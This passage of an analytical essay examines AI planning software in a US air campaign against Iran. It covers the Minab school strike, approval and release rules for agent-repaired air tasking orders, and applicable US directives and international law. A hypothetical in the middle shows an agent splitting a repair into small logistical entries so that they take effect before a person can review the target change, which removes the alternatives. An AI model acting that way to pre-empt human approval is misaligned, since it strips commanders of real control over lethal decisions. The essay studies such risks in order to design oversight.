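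Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarizing documents for Maven, and thinks language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting targets.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from treating Maven and Claude as one system. Maven could find objects in images years before it had a language model, and an observer who sees a ranked list on the screen cannot tell which component produced it. A model that only summarizes reports can also affect the ranking of targets, for instance by leaving out an old report that a building had changed hands. None of these reports describes Claude matching aircraft with targets or writing an air tasking order. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to The Washington Post.

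The Pentagon was already replacing Claude when the war began. It had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let Claude be used in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic sued.

### Did software set the pace?

The United States had been preparing for this war for a long time, so Cooper's statement does not by itself show that AI made it possible to strike 1,000 targets in a day. A former senior defense official told The Washington Post that the military had developed plans and targets for Iran over decades. Staff added hundreds more locations in the last weeks before the attack, and the IDF has said that Israel and the United States spent thousands of hours building their lists. Aircraft had been arriving in the region since mid-January. Hadley and colleagues estimate that close to 300 fighters and at least 20 bombers took part. Bashi,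 who has an interest in promoting his software, also credits the speed of the opening days to strike programs that the Israelis had planned beforehand.

The fall in the daily average fits this explanation. The pace was highest on the first day, when planners could use their prepared list, and fell to about a fifth of that by the second month. But this is only weak evidence against a large effect from software, because the best targets were gone by then and munitions may have been running low.

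Earlier wars show that a high tempo of flying does not require AI. In 1991, when staff planned on paper, the United States and its allies flew more than 116,000 sorties in six weeks, or about 2,800 a day. In 2003, with TBMCS, they flew nearly 21,000 strike sorties in four weeks, or about 750 a day. Both rates were higher than the roughly 420 combat flights a day over Iran, although the counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of flight, and one aircraft with precision weapons can now hit several targets.

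Software more plausibly helped prepare the targets. According to the Bloomberg investigation, the order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time than in past conflicts to finalize their list. With Maven, they did in minutes what used to take hours. Staff still have to sort and rank a long list of old targets and match them with the weapons available that week, and software can do much of this. Software may have mattered even more later, when staff had to find mobile launchers and other targets that no prewar list could contain.

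Both explanations are probably partly right, but no public evidence shows how much each contributed. Measuring that would require figures for how many of the targets dated from before the war, how many people worked on each day's plan, and how long the planning took with and without Maven.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. Earlier reports gave higher figures, some of 175 or more. In April the local Iranian prosecutor lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, a figure that includes a fetus.

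According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that the United States was responsible and that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile the Navy launches from ships. As of June, the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians there.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it got its own entrances soon afterwards. It also had a website and had been visible online for years, as The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports. But Central Command officers took the coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

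One analyst had noticed the change and in 2019 recorded it in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Meanwhile, staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter why the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

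Later reports have added two causes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the target-development software had displayed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Harici, citing the same sources, reports that a target could go on the strike list only if a senior officer approved it.

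The other cause is over-reliance on AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. They also blamed staff cuts, which had reduced the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

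Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The addition shows that Palantir thought such a check was worth having, but Maven could still have worked as designed in February without it.

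Several people reject the idea that AI was the main cause. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame the analysts who missed or failed to record the change. They think the base had probably been on a target list for years and a simple internet search could have prevented the attack. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

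These accounts are mostly compatible. The error began in a database that people maintained, years before anyone combined Maven with a language model. The charge that AI encouraged a hurried staff to skip or shorten checks that might have found the error rests on unnamed officials. The reports also do not make clear whether the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed appeared in Maven or in another program. If they appeared in Maven, the staff's main mistake was ignoring the software rather than trusting it too much.

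The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but as of early December 2026 they do not appear to be public. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report for further examination. As of early July, the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review, while another source said that both could have been done at the same time. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings in July, and Stewart and Ali (2026) reported similar demands in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been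 nearly complete for months.

### How a wrong entry passes through a sound plan

Even a perfect scheduling program would have kept the school in the plan, because the program takes each target's location, value and list of suitable weapons from the target's record. If the record describes a school as a naval building, every later step can work correctly and still produce a strike on the school.

The table shows how such an entry moves through the planning process. It is a general illustration because the military has not published the steps it took for Minab.

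| Step | Question it answers | Result for a school recorded as a naval building |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Does the target serve the commander's objectives? | Yes, since enemy naval buildings do |
| No-strike check | Is this location on the no-strike list? | No, unless someone has entered the school there |
| Weaponeering | Which weapon would destroy a building of this size? | A correct answer for the building |
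| Civilian harm estimate | Who else is nearby? | Too low if it treats the people inside as military |
| Scheduling | Which missile or aircraft can reach it, and when? | A workable time and weapon |
| First damage assessment | Did the weapon hit and damage the intended target? | Yes |

A plan for this strike could easily have counted as viable in an experiment like DASH, where the simulated targets match their descriptions in the data.

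A better optimizer would not help, because the error is in the building's recorded value. Suppose the record gives the building a value of 10, when its real military value is zero, and one missile has a 90 percent chance of destroying it. The assignment formula then gives an expected gain of 9 points of enemy value removed. The formula has no term for the children, so the program may even assign a second missile to raise the expected gain to 9.9.

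Lowering the value of targets with old records wouldn't be enough. If planners thought a building's record had a 90 percent chance of being right, the building's value would fall from 10 to 9, and it would still rank above a confirmed target worth 6. The discount accounts for the missile wasted if the record is wrong, but not for the deaths of the people inside.

A fixed rule would work better. The program could set xᵢⱼ to 0 for every target whose record is older than some limit, as it does for targets on the no-strike list, until an analyst has checked a recent image. Assuming each check took half an hour, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Some sites would take much longer, but a military that spent weeks moving aircraft into position could probably have found the time. The warnings CNN described seem to have been a weaker version of this rule, because commanders could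 go ahead without the check.

AI could also help find the errors. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review, according to The Decoder. Such a check might well have flagged the school in Minab. It would be less useful for buildings with no sign or website, but staff might come to rely on it for those too. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly already believed Maven performed a check it did not, so planning staff need to know which checks their software makes and which ones people still have to do.

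## Where drafting ends and execution begins

A draft plan has no effect until an authorized person adopts it, while execution changes what forces do. The difference is obvious when a commander approves a plan, a technician types up the order and a squadron reads it, but less so when software writes, sends and keeps revising the order.

Drafting could end and execution begin at any of four points: when the commander approves the plan, when the order is published, when a unit or an uncrewed aircraft loads it without anyone retyping it, or when a mission already in the air is changed. A staff's choice among these points has large consequences, as a single tanker failure shows.

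### One tanker and three flights

In an invented example, the Hawthorn flight is due to bomb a command bunker at 04:15 and needs 24,000 pounds of fuel from the tanker on Track Elm at 03:30. Juniper, which will bomb a bridge, and Larch, which will protect both strikes from enemy fighters, each need 20,000 pounds from the same tanker at about the same time. If that tanker drops out, the three flights still need 64,000 pounds, but the only other tanker in reach, on Track Ash, can spare 42,000.

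An AI agent sends Juniper and Larch to Track Ash, which uses 40,000 pounds of fuel. Hawthorn gets no fuel before its strike, but it can still reach its secondary target, an ammunition bunker closer to base. The command bunker has the highest value of the three targets, so the agent assigns it to Juniper, whose bombs suit it, and drops the bridge from the plan.

| Flight | Original plan | After the repair |
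|---|---|---|
| Hawthorn | Refuel on Track Elm, bomb the command bunker | Skip the first refueling, bomb the ammunition bunker |
| Juniper | Refuel on Track Elm, bomb the bridge | Refuel on Track Ash, bomb the command bunker |
| Larch | Refuel on Track Elm, provide fighter cover | Refuel on Track Ash, provide fighter cover |

This repair gives two flights different targets and leaves the bridge standing. A one-line summary could read "Track Elm canceled, two flights moved to Track Ash", which would be true but would omit those effects and make the repair sound like a matter for the tanker planners.

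Code that checks fixed rules would pass the repair, because every target is on the approved list and every flight has enough fuel and a suitable weapon. It would not account for the army's need to have the bridge down by dawn unless someone had entered that as a rule. It also would not check how carefully the staff had studied an ammunition bunker that was only a fallback.

### Approval and publication

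Suppose the air component commander approves the master air attack plan (MAAP) at 10:00 the day before the strike, and the production team publishes the air tasking order at 15:00.

If mechanics withdraw the tanker at 08:00, the agent is clearly still drafting. It can try hundreds of repairs without moving an aircraft, and the commander can reject the result at the briefing. The danger is that a commander who sees only the repaired plan won't know an earlier version included the bridge, and so is unlikely to ask for it back.

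If the tanker drops out at noon, after the commander has approved the plan, the agent could repair the plan in seconds and the order could still go out on time with two changed targets. The Air Force manual describes no separate approval of the finished order, so the commander's approval would cover only the original plan. Someone on the production team might notice the changes, but only by comparing the order with the plan the commander approved. Software could easily make that comparison and send each changed target, weapon or time back to an officer with the authority to approve it.

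By 18:00 the order has been published to the force, and the manual requires the chief of combat operations or the senior offensive duty officer to approve any change. The same repair has no named approver if it is made three hours before publication. This gap is probably an accident, because people used to make every change between approval and publication and could be expected to mention a new target.

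Publication still matters because squadrons then plan flights from the order, and ground commanders and allies rely on it. Before that, the center can rewrite it without telling anyone. A program with permission to publish can therefore change what many people do even before any aircraft takes off. People can still stop the strike that evening, but a correction has to reach everyone who received the first version.

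### Loading the order and changing it in flight

Squadron planners who read an order to plan a flight also check it, even if nobody asks them to. A planner who sees that Hawthorn's main target is now an ammunition bunker may call the center to ask why. Retyping the order introduces errors, which is a good reason to eliminate it, but a squadron that loads the order straight into its planning software should still have planners read it.

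An uncrewed aircraft may accept an order automatically, with no one at the receiving end to read it. Publishing the order then also loads it onto the aircraft, and the order works more like a computer program than an instruction. Ground crew can hold the aircraft before takeoff, but stopping it afterward requires a working radio or satellite link, unless the designers have programmed it to turn back when it loses contact.

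A digital signature could tie the commander's approval to the version of the file that the aircraft loads. The signature is a code that software computes from the file's exact contents and a secret key, so any later change to the file makes the code invalid. An aircraft could reject a new target, weapon or attack time that lacked an authorized officer's signature. This works only if the agent has no access to the key and the officer reads what the signature covers.

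Now suppose the tanker fails at 02:50, when Hawthorn is already flying. Under the present procedure, duty officers work out a change, a superior approves it, a technician enters it, and a controller relays it to the crew. Each of them can question the new target. An agent connected directly to the cockpit displays could leave only the crew to do so. They could still refuse to drop their bombs at 04:15, but they would know much less than the center about why the target had changed.

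### Three ways to release the repair

The agent has its repair ready at 02:51, and the flights need new instructions by 03:10 to reach Track Ash on time. The center could require approval before the repair takes effect, let it take effect after five minutes unless someone objects, or let it take effect immediately.

| | Waits for approval | Takes effect unless someone objects | Takes effect at once |
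|---|---|---|---|
| When crews get new instructions | When the duty officer approves, by 03:10 at the latest | 02:56 | 02:51 |
| If the duty officer is busy | Three flights head for a track with no tanker | The repair goes ahead unread | The repair has already gone out |
| How a person stops it | By withholding approval | By objecting within five minutes | By sending another change |

Waiting for approval is the most cautious rule for choosing targets, but it can endanger crews. If nobody answers, the flights may have to turn back or land elsewhere. A good system would give them a safe instruction in the meantime, such as holding near Track Ash without taking fuel, and leave the choice of targets to the duty officer.

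On a busy night, the objection rule comes close to automatic release. Suppose that the agent proposes 30 repairs an hour and the duty officer needs three minutes to read each one. The officer can read 20, and the other ten would wait under the approval rule. Under the objection rule they take effect unread, and the log shows that nobody objected to them. An article on command responsibility in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, considers commanders who have only seconds to authorize a strike. A commander's silence over so short a time doesn't show whether the commander agrees.

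Automatic release gets help to the crews fastest and leaves 84 minutes to reverse a bad choice before the bombs fall, but the better choice may become impossible much sooner. Once the tanker on Track Ash has given Juniper 20,000 pounds of fuel, it has only 22,000 left to give, 2,000 too few for Hawthorn. So from about 03:30, nobody can send Hawthorn to the command bunker as first planned. A person can still cancel the strike on the ammunition bunker, but that does not restore the earlier options.

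These cases suggest that the line between drafting and execution depends less on the hour than on whether a person has to act before the agent's change takes effect. Under the approval rule, the agent is still drafting at 02:51, even though aircraft are in the air. Under automatic release, it is executing. It would also have been executing at noon the day before if its changed targets had gone into the order without anyone reading them. The agent is also executing under the objection rule, unless the center can show that someone read the repair and chose to let it through.

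### Does a signature settle it?

Many officers would say that any agent is only drafting if a person signs the order. Admiral Brad Cooper took this view during the Iran campaign when he said that "humans will always make final decisions", a statement Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote at the start of their study. There is a good case for this view. Commanders have always approved plans that other people wrote, and nobody thinks the majors on a MAAP team are in command. A signature also identifies one person who had the power to refuse and must answer for the result. Software cannot be court-martialed, so a rule giving it a share of the authority would only make the responsible person harder to find.

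The main objection is that an officer can sign a plan without understanding it. Senior officers reportedly had to approve targets before the strike on the school in Minab, and this requirement did not prevent it. Cooper's supporters could reply that careless approval is the signer's failure, and that officers can be just as careless with a plan their own staff wrote.

That reply works well for blame but less well for prevention. A commander can ask a major what the team left out and why, and the major will usually know, but an agent's explanation may not match what it did. A signature also cannot cover repairs that the agent makes afterwards. Cooper's position is therefore sound only if forces carry out the signed version and the signer had enough time and information to reject it.

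### Options and defaults

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, question the common assumption that these systems are harmless because they only assist people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, also reject this assumption, which has kept such software from closer scrutiny, and argue that the software already shapes decisions to kill.

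The tanker repair supports them. The duty officer sees one plan and a button to approve it. A different plan would give Hawthorn its 24,000 pounds of fuel from Track Ash and let it bomb the command bunker as intended, but without fighter cover. An experienced officer might accept that risk if enemy fighters had stayed on the ground all week. But the agent discarded the option before the officer saw anything, and with less than 20 minutes left the officer is unlikely to go looking for it, so the agent has made most of the decision.

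One can object that the same argument would apply to maps, fuel tables and staff briefings, which all influence commanders, yet nobody says that a map shares in a decision. The idea could also give a commander an excuse, since spreading blame over a whole system can leave nobody responsible.

A commander can remain fully answerable for a choice that software largely shaped, because influence on a decision is not the same as responsibility for it. Researchers could measure that influence in an exercise by taking several workable plans, changing which one appears first, and recording what officers choose. If officers nearly always pick the first plan, whichever it is, the software's ranking is largely determining the choice. If they often reject it for good reasons, the software is closer to a staff aid. The published results of the Air Force's DASH experiments, which timed crews using ranked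 lists, do not include such a test.

In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande of CSIS, a Washington research center, argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the drone. They would apply the Pentagon's rules to any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". They also want the United States to build more autonomous forces quickly.

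Those words would cover almost any agent in an operations center, including one that only assigns tankers. The formal definition is narrower because it requires the agent to be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. An agent that needed approval for every repair would not meet it. The narrower definition is more useful because it depends on what the agent is permitted to do.

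### Judging each change by its consequences

A center could also let an agent make small changes freely and require approval for serious ones. Scale AI proposes rules like this for its own agents, separating reversible steps from strikes. In *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), the company expects agents to take "actions of greater consequence" as the technology matures, with commanders stepping in only for the most crucial decisions. It also says systems may need full autonomy for extended periods where an enemy jams communications.

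Scale AI sells these systems, but the principle does not depend on the company. The principle resembles what air forces already do with late targets, where the day's directive determines which strikes the chief of combat operations can approve and which must go higher. It also uses people's attention sensibly, because an officer who has to approve every change of radio frequency will have less time to consider a change of target.

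People can't always tell in advance which changes are serious. Suppose the agent submits its repair as three separate entries. The first two move Larch and Juniper to Track Ash. Neither changes a target, so both take effect at once, and 40,000 of the tanker's 42,000 pounds of fuel are now committed. The agent then asks permission to divert Hawthorn to the ammunition bunker, because Hawthorn has no fuel for anything else. The duty officer can refuse, but two changes that looked purely logistical have already removed the alternative.

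Software could guard against this by comparing the order before and after the whole repair. It could ask for approval if any flight had a new target, weapon or attack time, if any target dropped out, or if a change used up the last fuel that another flight could reach. The Hawthorn repair would fail several of these tests. Running them is much simpler than planning the repair, so ordinary code could do it separately from the agent.

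Sorting changes by consequence would still miss some consequences. Delaying a strike from 04:15 to 08:15 may look like a small change in the data, even if the road beside the target is empty at 04:15 and full of commuters at 08:15. A rule for attack times would catch that case, but only if someone had thought to write one. Sorting by consequence is nevertheless the most workable of the three approaches, provided that unfamiliar kinds of change go to a person by default and the commander, not the supplier, sets the thresholds.

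### The US directive on autonomous weapons

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

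The directive permits both kinds. They must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are certain defensive systems under human supervision. No general rule requires a person to approve each strike. According to War on the Rocks, Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite a US requirement on autonomous weapons that does not exist.

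Planning software mostly falls outside the directive, which excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways likewise say the directive does not extend to software that recommends targets or presents ranked courses of action. The Air Force calls its operations center package a weapon system, but that name alone probably doesn't bring the software under the directive, since it contains no weapon.

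Direct loading makes the boundary less clear. If Hawthorn were an uncrewed aircraft that accepted new targets from the agent automatically, the two together could select and engage a target with no operator involved. The Pentagon might answer that people had selected the ammunition bunker when they approved the target list. But a list of targets across a whole theater is much broader than the directive's examples of a specific target group, which are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships.

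The same repair would probably stay outside the directive if the aircraft had pilots aboard. An uncrewed tanker that chose which flight to refuel would probably be outside it too, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms, even though in the Hawthorn case the tanker's choice would determine which targets were bombed.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. In a letter, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the update would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire resulting from targeting recommendations from decision-support software.

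Congress may settle the matter. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called that a "big change".

The Senate committee's version is more specific. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. In the Hawthorn case, such records could show why the agent gave up the bridge. The bill would also make DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's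 budget by two-thirds the same year. When Liang wrote in the summer, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate provisions.

Applying the whole directive to planning software could delay fixes. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Kessel Run releases new software continually, and a staff waiting for three senior officials to approve an update might have to keep using a version with known faults.

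Some of the directive's other requirements would transfer easily, such as the one that the screen clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. That would have helped the Central Command staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also favors tighter definitions over a full rewrite, partly because people confuse autonomous weapons with the newer idea of "agentic warfare".

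### The duties of people who plan attacks

International law applies more directly to planning. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack likely to cause excessive harm. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts that customary law requires many similar precautions.

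Because the article says "plan or decide", a staff officer cannot leave all the checking to the commander who approves the plan. The law binds people and states, not software, so if an agent drafts the plan, the duty to check stays with those who direct the agent, adopt its draft and approve the attack. In practice, each of them may assume that another person, or the software, has verified the target.

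What counts as feasible depends partly on the time available. At 02:51 Hawthorn's fuel sets a real limit, but a five-minute objection window is a limit that someone at the center chose and could have made longer. A military that chose a very short window would find it harder to argue that it had no time to check.

Two other requirements in the article affect repairs. If planners can choose between several targets that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. The agent's choice between the bridge and the ammunition bunker could be such a choice, and it cannot be made properly with an assignment formula that has no term for danger to civilians. The article also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, so someone must be able to stop a strike after launch, at least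 where the weapon and the circumstances allow it.

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but it does not mention planning software. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that such a review would not be enough for decision-support systems, and that militaries should build legal safeguards into the software's design and into each stage of targeting where they use it. This makes sense for a planning agent, because a program that is lawful when it only drafts orders can raise legal problems if someone later gives it permission to send them.

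### The US-China understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes two versions of the commitment. In one, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major operation should be "launched" without a person.

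The difference is large for an air operations center. The broader version would cover the choice of Hawthorn's new target. Under the narrower one, a person might only have to start the campaign, and software could then revise thousands of missions without breaking the agreement. Neither version defines "involved", so a duty officer who let an objection window expire might count.

Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The agreement is a useful sign that both governments see the danger, but a staff could not write a procedure from it.

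### The pauses in a daily cycle

Bessent's word "launched" covers only the first day of a war. The daily tasking cycle exists to coordinate aircraft, but it also gives people regular chances to limit or stop an attack as the war continues. Software that revised the order continuously could remove most of those chances.

| Pause in the daily cycle | What it gives people time to do | With a continuously revised order |
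|---|---|---|
| New guidance each day | Narrow or change the aims of the campaign | Survives only if commanders keep a fixed time for it |
| Target list normally closes 36 hours before flying | Consider a new target after the first reaction to an attack has passed | Disappears, because targets can enter at any hour |
| Briefing on the MAAP | Look at a whole day's strikes together | Weakens, because later changes arrive one at a time |
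| About 12 hours between publication and flying | Hear objections from units, lawyers and allies, or act on a diplomatic message | Shrinks to the time it takes to send a change |
| End of the order, usually after 24 hours | Let the strikes stop by not issuing another | Disappears, because the order never runs out |

The last pause may matter most in a crisis. Under the present system, a campaign continues only if commanders approve a new plan every day. If a government hesitates and the commander withholds the next plan, the planned strikes run out. An order that never ends would apply the objection rule to a whole war, so if the government hesitated, the strikes would continue until somebody intervened.

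Rosen and Anderson-Samways list escalation among the risks of decision-support software. If two opposing forces both replanned every ten minutes, each could in principle respond to the other 432 times in three days, compared with three times under daily orders. The real number would be far smaller because aircraft need hours to arm, fly and return. But each side could commit itself to new targets before its leaders had understood the last exchange.

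Scale AI regards the pauses as a weakness and says agents will eliminate the "interruption, pause, or suspension of activity" that the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz warned against. It also expects an enemy that knows it will be outpaced to be less likely to attack. That could be true of an enemy still deciding whether to start a war. Once fighting has begun, the slower side might strike early, or hand more decisions to its own software, because it fears having no time later. Clausewitz himself argued in the first chapter of *On War* that uninterrupted action would drive a war toward extremes.

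The daily cycle slows escalation, but imperfectly. The staff work on several orders at once, so a government that wants to stop quickly has to cancel plans already in production. Dynamic targeting also lets a force attack a new target within minutes, though a targeting cell can handle only a few such targets at a time. That limit frustrated General Franks in 2003, but it also makes it hard to widen an attack suddenly in response to one piece of bad news.

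A slow order can also get people killed. If an analyst discovers at midnight that a target is a school, a system that updates every mission at once is much better than one that depends on a chain of phone calls. A center could therefore let software suspend a strike immediately when new evidence casts doubt on the target, but make any new target wait for a person's approval or for the next day's list.

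Even suspending a strike would need care. If the doubtful target is a missile battery that threatens Hawthorn's route, suspending the strike leaves Hawthorn exposed. The software would have to warn Hawthorn's crew and hold them outside the battery's range until someone decided whether they should continue.
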